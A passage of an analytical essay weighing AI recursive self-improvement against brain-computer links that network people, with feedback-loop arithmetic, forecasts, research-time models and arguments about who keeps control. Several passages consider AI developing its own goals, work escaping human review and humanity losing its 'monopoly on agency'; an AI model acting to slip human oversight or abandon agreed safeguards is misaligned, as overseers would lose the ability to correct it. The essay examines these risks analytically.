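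According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the key stages of training without human help. But METR found no conclusive evidence of any major obstacle that would slow progress over the next year.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A laboratory could double its pace once and then continue at the new speed. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each gain has to lead to another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition for a laboratory where people still do part of the research:

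r × u × c > 1

The formula uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, to measure capability. In the formula, r is the percentage by which training efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent. The term u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The term c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises about 2.7 times, a factor chosen to make the units cancel.

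With efficiency and effort both tripling each year, r is 1. Based on past models, c appears to be about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if u is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive for the condition to hold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 per cent for each point that Claude's score rises. The score rose by 16 points from February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is about what sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent would produce. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated, in which case the true gain per point is below 9 per cent.

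These figures give 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. An improvement in efficiency would lead to a further improvement 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. Including the original improvement, the total would be about 2.5 times the original. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still more than double what researchers achieve, so METR's finding at Anthropic is compatible with a result below 1.

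It is also compatible with a result above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the loop to the reproduction number of an epidemic and shows that it can pass 1 before any acceleration becomes visible. The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

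Published experiments have not settled whether AI can accelerate its own improvement. Huxiu describes a system that ran by itself for eight days and found seven improvements. It also describes a mid-sized model that improved in eight successive rounds by editing its own parameters, but the same method failed to help smaller models and sometimes damaged them. Wen (2026) surveys such work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making them, but does not find that improvement reliably accelerates.

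Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Agents could become extremely good at tasks that a program can check, such as much of mathematics and coding, while improving slowly at everything else. A narrow system might then discover a learning method that works more widely, such as one that needs far fewer examples, and the broad capabilities would catch up.

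### Forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives one of the faster forecasts. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He says he holds this view reluctantly, though his company has a commercial interest in people believing it.

Earlier forecasters expected less acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have outstanding prediction records, gave 8 per cent. Both groups answered before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

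On an earnings call on 28 October 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. He expected recursive self-improvement (RSI) to speed them up further over the next twelve months, the newsletter writer therandomarchivist reports in *2027*.

Even if AI research does accelerate, the effects on economic output could take much longer to appear. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the delay could be many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough for an explosion.

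## Which of the two would change more

AI research could speed up years before most people noticed any difference in their lives, so whether a singularity would matter more than a networked humanity depends on what counts as mattering. Premise 5, that linking people would bring a larger gain than strong AI, could be about the pace of discovery, how much people's lives change, who decides what happens, or how good the result is for people.

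### Four meanings of "matter"

Science can advance a great deal while changing very few lives. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures, according to which an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Even if every proof is correct, most people will notice nothing for years. A link that let parents feel their baby's hunger would change family life a great deal but add very little to science.

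Causing a change is also different from deciding on it. For example, AI systems might find a way to double the human lifespan, and voters might then choose whether to allow the treatment. Someone could reasonably consider either the discovery or the vote more important.

The size of a change doesn't tell us whether it is good. Human extinction would be about the largest change AI could cause, so a person could accept that AI would change the world more and still hope for the networked humanity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones gives a reason to expect some harms before most of the benefits. He compares an economy to a chain, in which strengthening one link does little for the whole but breaking one can do great damage. An AI system that was superb at software and ordinary at everything else might add little to growth, yet a criminal could use it to hack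 the financial system.

### A model of research time

The pace of discovery is the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose a research project consists of 30 per cent communication, 40 per cent thinking and 30 per cent physical experiment, one after the other. If faster links removed all the communication time, research would run at

1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times the old pace

If AI instead did both the communicating and the thinking *k* times as fast, the pace would be

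1 / (0.7/*k* + 0.3)

AI overtakes the linked people when *k* reaches 1.75. However fast the AI becomes, research can't exceed 3.3 times its old pace, because experiments still take as long as before.

The shares are made-up numbers, so it is worth changing them. If communication takes a share *c* of the time and thinking a share *t*, AI overtakes at

*k* = 1 + *c*/*t*

The experiments drop out of this formula because neither side speeds them up. They only set the ceiling.

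| Invented example | Communication / thinking / experiment | Linked people | AI overtakes at | AI's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 30 / 40 / 30 | 1.43 times | *k* = 1.75 | 3.3 times |
| Drug trial | 10 / 20 / 70 | 1.11 times | *k* = 1.5 | 1.43 times |
| Pure mathematics | 20 / 80 / 0 | 1.25 times | *k* = 1.25 | none |
| Very large collaboration | 60 / 20 / 20 | 2.5 times | *k* = 4 | 5 times |

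Fields do seem to differ in this way. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because researchers in other subjects have to wait for physical tests. DeBardeleben gives the example of a table of the largest known networks in which no point has more than a given number of connections and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. The table has 126 entries, and researchers had replaced records in it 192 times in 2026 by early October. He cautions that the table's older history is incomplete and that the burst of new records does not prove AI caused it. Commercial aviation would probably speed up much less. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 per cent of what slows it. Even perfect AI would then speed the field up about 1.4 times, since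 people would still have to build prototypes and satisfy regulators.

Both formulas overstate the gain. Faster output doesn't help people listen or read faster, so if half the communication time is spent listening and reading, linked people reach only 1 / 0.85, or 1.18 times the old pace. Much of the other half may be waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. If reviewers could write their comments instantly, the author would still wait most of the 17 weeks.

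The generosity to AI lies in letting it take over the communication. If people still have to discuss everything at their own speed, AI shortens only the thinking, and the pace becomes

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/*k*)

AI now has to be four times as fast to overtake the linked people, and its ceiling falls to 1.67. If communication takes more time than thinking, AI never overtakes the linked people. So premise 5 can be true in this model even with infinitely fast AI, but only if people must take part in every discussion, those discussions take longer than the thinking, and better links remove nearly all of that discussion time.

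### What the model leaves out

Choosing a better problem can be worth more than finishing a poor one sooner. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, and they multiply the productivities of these four stages. Doubling the value of the questions therefore doubles the result, however slow the tests are, whereas if the stages' times were added instead, speeding up one stage would soon stop helping. Networked people might find better questions by noticing connections between fields, but so might an AI system that had read the literature of those fields.

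The number of researchers is also missing. A laboratory can add AI researchers by adding computers. Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk to AI specialists, observed that the human side of a network can't exceed a few billion people however good the network is, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom".

AI might also speed up the experiments, which would raise the limit on the total speedup. Hebenstreit and colleagues work through a 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of those 12 months are waiting that nobody can shorten, such as the time cells take to grow. If AI does the cognitive work 100 times as fast, the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months.

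Those factors come from the best results in narrow tasks. The team consulted eight senior researchers, and seven thought the factor for running experiments was too high. Seven also thought the factor for generating hypotheses was too high. The researchers put cognitive work at 73 per cent of their own projects, close to the two-thirds in the example.

The most important omission is probably time. Removing communication is a one-off gain, because the time spent on it can't fall below zero, but *k* can keep rising. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds something similar in American economic history. It concludes that automating a task helps mainly because machines improve faster than the people they replace. It estimates that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure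 is rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

Their forecasts are much less dramatic than that history might suggest. If AI continues the past pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060. Until machines can do the last few tasks, the people doing them hold back everything else. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these weak links. For instance, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecast is higher because its author expects automation to come sooner.

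The networked humanity might change more if the tasks people still do are weak links that hold back the economy, because speeding up those tasks would then be very valuable. But faster input would help only with tasks slowed by typing or talking, and those aren't what slow down a nurse or a plumber.

### The case for networked people

People have to take part in every discussion only if they contribute something that AI can't, or something they refuse to hand over. The usual suggestion is that people would set the goals. Vinge paraphrases the writer David Brin, who pictured computers as an extra layer of the brain that supplies processing power while the organic part supplies "desire, setting goals and aims". Jones similarly says that in research, people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

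This is a good argument that people matter, but a weak one that their input speed does. "Cure malaria" is a goal that would occupy thousands of researchers for years, and an average typist can enter it in three seconds, though the details take longer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a series of decisions, and the person has to specify each one that the agent can't guess. In one simulation, an agent that guesses nothing requires 1.05 units of effort from its user per decision, 1 for specifying and 0.05 for checking. An agent that guesses 99 per cent of what the user wants requires 0.06 units, of which 0.01 is for specifying. Instant specifying would therefore save nearly all the effort in the first case and a sixth of it in the second.

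Liang's numbers are assumptions, but the simulation also supports the other side. If a fixed share of decisions needs a person, doubling the size of a task doubles the human effort, so very large projects would still need a great many people. Liang lists exceptions, including an agent that learns what its user wants during the task and one that develops its own goals and needs no instructions. Liang's model excludes the second case, but a defender of premise 5 has to address it, because an AI-driven singularity may be such a case.

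The argument from goals therefore depends on people keeping control. DeBardeleben argues that they should, because institutions can hold a person responsible for a decision in a way that affects that person's future, and they can't yet do this to an AI agent. But this doesn't guarantee that people will stay in charge. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of the changes ended up with no human review.

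Control does not require much output either. An order to stop carries one bit. The hard part is knowing when to give it, which depends on how well people understand what the machines are doing. Vinge (2005) hoped that intelligence amplification might let researchers keep up as events approached a runaway, and he thought the internet could let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow those events. He claimed only that this might allow some thoughtful control, not that it would slow the transition. People would need help to read and understand more, which an interface that only let them express themselves faster would not provide.

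The most attractive argument for linking people is that it could settle conflicts no other invention can. Cheap desalination might end a dispute over a river, but it wouldn't help two peoples who claim the same holy city. If each could feel what the city means to the other, they might agree to share it.

Two sides might also understand each other perfectly and still want the same thing. The argument for a faster network is strongest where the obstacle is distrust. Two governments may each be willing to disarm but unable to prove that they mean it. A link that revealed intentions could help them disarm, provided that neither side could fake the signal or change its mind the next day. But it would help by making their intentions credible, which has little to do with speed, since a reliable answer to "Do you intend to attack?" needs only one bit. Leaders would also have to accept a device that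 could reveal what they wanted to hide.

### The case for AI

A fast link should be able to do for AI systems whatever it does for people, sooner and more cheaply, because copies of a model, unlike brains, already share a format for their internal data. This argument and premise 4 both assume that close connections make a group more capable, but MoltBook's agents communicated easily and achieved very little together. Someone who doubts that bandwidth would make humanity wiser should also doubt that it would make a crowd of agents wiser, although a laboratory can reorganise its agents overnight.

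AI systems also don't tire. A week has 168 hours, so an AI researcher that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, but it needs processors and electricity for all of those hours.

The remaining argument is that slow humans hold back any system they belong to. The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis*, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar shortfall of 0.23.

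This is weaker support than it first appears, because the person was sometimes the better of the two and the AI held the pair back. The averages also mix speed with accuracy and creative quality, so they can't show that slowness was the problem. A person who overrules a correct answer would do the same harm with a faster interface, only sooner.

Pairs of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The result is still consistent with an arrangement where people set goals and AI pursues them.

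Calling people a drag on the system also assumes that the AI alone and the human-AI pair have the same goal. In an experiment they do, because the researchers choose the task and decide what counts as a good score. Outside the laboratory, AI working alone might be faster at producing something nobody wants, so people who slow it down to check its direction are sometimes right to do so.

### Which would come first

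A link between brains needs software that can interpret brain signals. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* says that AI will speed up Merge's research and that Merge's interfaces will benefit from AI that can interpret users' intent and adapt to each user. Casey Harrell's speech implant already relies on a neural network and a language model. If deeper links need better AI, a networked humanity can't come before that AI does.

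The network doesn't necessarily have to wait for *strong* AI. Harrell's decoder is far from matching people at cognitive work in general, and somewhat better decoders might be enough to link people by words. Sharing thoughts that nobody has put into words is much harder, and Bostrom's argument that the most powerful link would need a general artificial intelligence applies mainly to that. So strong AI would probably have to come before the kind of network that might transform humanity, though a more modest network could come earlier.

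A ten-year head start for faster links could matter little or a lot, depending on how good the AI is. Suppose that in one world faster links give people the full 1.43 times the old pace from today, while in another nothing changes for ten years and then AI arrives. If AI immediately reaches its ceiling of 3.3 times the old pace, the second world catches up a little over two years after AI arrives. If *k* is only 3, which gives a pace of 1.9, catching up takes nearly ten years.

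If strong AI comes first and then designs the links between people, premise 5 would compare AI with one of its own products, and people will disagree about which deserves the credit. Linked people might still bring a larger change than anything else AI made possible, but the network would not be an alternative to AI.

### Whether the two are one process

Vinge came to see the routes to a singularity as "concurrent and interacting". By 2010 his list included Digital Gaia, his name for a world full of networked sensors and processors. He asked what would happen if most or all of the routes succeeded, and compared the result to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared over millions of years. He expected as much variety to appear within decades.

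Vinge also warned that extreme amplification of human intelligence would not be "especially safe" if it came abruptly, because people are naturally bloody-minded, though he said it could come gradually. He was replying to the many enthusiasts who thought that people who were becoming steadily smarter would find the singularity no harder to navigate than earlier revolutions. Five years earlier, he had passed on his friend Mike Gannis's warning that people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, which machines designed from scratch might lack. In response, Vinge proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. He thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any individual.

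That answer works better for ordinary networks than for implants. Billions of people already have phones, but early brain implants would probably go to patients, soldiers and the rich. A small group that thought together much faster than everyone else would not be a networked humanity.

Beren Millidge goes further than Vinge in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* (2023), which he labels much more speculative than his earlier posts. He expects people and AI systems to merge into the same networks because, he argues, brains and large neural networks represent the world in similar ways, as patterns in which meanings add and combine. If so, a fairly simple translation could turn a state of one into a state of the other. People could then download skills, share memories, and eventually form societies of linked brains and machines.

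Millidge's prediction clearly illustrates what premise 4 would look like if it were true. But it depends on a similarity that researchers have not shown for memories or half-formed ideas, and it leaves out the possibility that a brain must grow the connections for a skill before it can use it. Millidge also does not think merging would end competition. He points out that ordinary people would be in much the same position whether their rivals were AI systems or enhanced humans.

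Millidge cares most about control. He argues that humanity needs a "monopoly on agency", much as a state needs a monopoly on force. Only people, perhaps heavily enhanced, and agents they closely supervise would be able to act independently. When he wrote this in 2023, he saw little evidence that AI could rapidly improve itself, and he thought interfaces might be feasible within a few decades. Since then, companies have put large numbers of agents to work, and METR has found that progress at Anthropic has sped up. If those trends continue, humanity could lose its monopoly long before it has the interfaces that were meant to protect it.

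Even if the two developments are parts of one process, their contributions can be compared. Suppose links remove all the communication time and AI thinks ten times as fast. With the original shares, research runs at 1 / 0.34, or 2.9 times the old pace. Without the AI, that falls to 1.43 times. Without the links, it falls to 2.7 times if AI can take over the communication, but to 1.56 times if people must still communicate at the usual speed. In that last case, the links and the AI contribute almost equally.

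### Four cases

The comparison depends mostly on two uncertainties. One is whether people are held back more by the body or device that carries a message (a channel limit) or by forming the message itself (a source limit). The other is whether AI's feedback loop is strong enough for each improvement to lead to another at least as large.

| Human limit | AI feedback loop | Faster discovery | Who decides |
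|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Weak | Could favour linked people | People |
| Channel | Strong | Favours AI | People at first, then uncertain |
| Source | Weak | Favours AI, moderately | People |
| Source | Strong | Favours AI by far | Depends on arrangements made beforehand |

Premise 5 is most likely to hold if there is a channel limit and a weak loop. People would then have finished thoughts that they couldn't express fast enough, and AI would improve without runaway growth. Linked people could come out ahead in projects that need a lot of human discussion, such as planning a city or negotiating a treaty. They might not in science, because a weak loop can still produce very useful AI. METR's best guess is that AI has already made Anthropic's research 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is more than the 1.43 times that linked people could reach with the original shares. However, METR's estimate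 is uncertain, and AI research involves few physical experiments.

If AI's self-improvement loop is strong and input speed is still what limits human communication, faster links would help people a great deal, but AI would soon surpass that gain. The links would matter most early on, by helping people coordinate a response while their decisions still had an effect. A strong loop would also bring better brain decoders, so people might still get their network, though AI would run it.

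If the limit is in the source and the loop is weak, neither a singularity nor a hive mind is likely soon. Faster interfaces would add little, and AI would keep improving at a pace people could follow. Better ways of organising groups or choosing what people read might then do more for humanity than faster input would.

If human communication is limited by the speed of thought rather than the speed of input, and AI strongly accelerates its own improvement, people would still think at their present speed while AI systems became more capable each month. AI would then bring faster and larger changes than the human network would. Whether people liked the result would depend largely on the goals and safeguards they had settled on beforehand, and on whether the AI kept to them.
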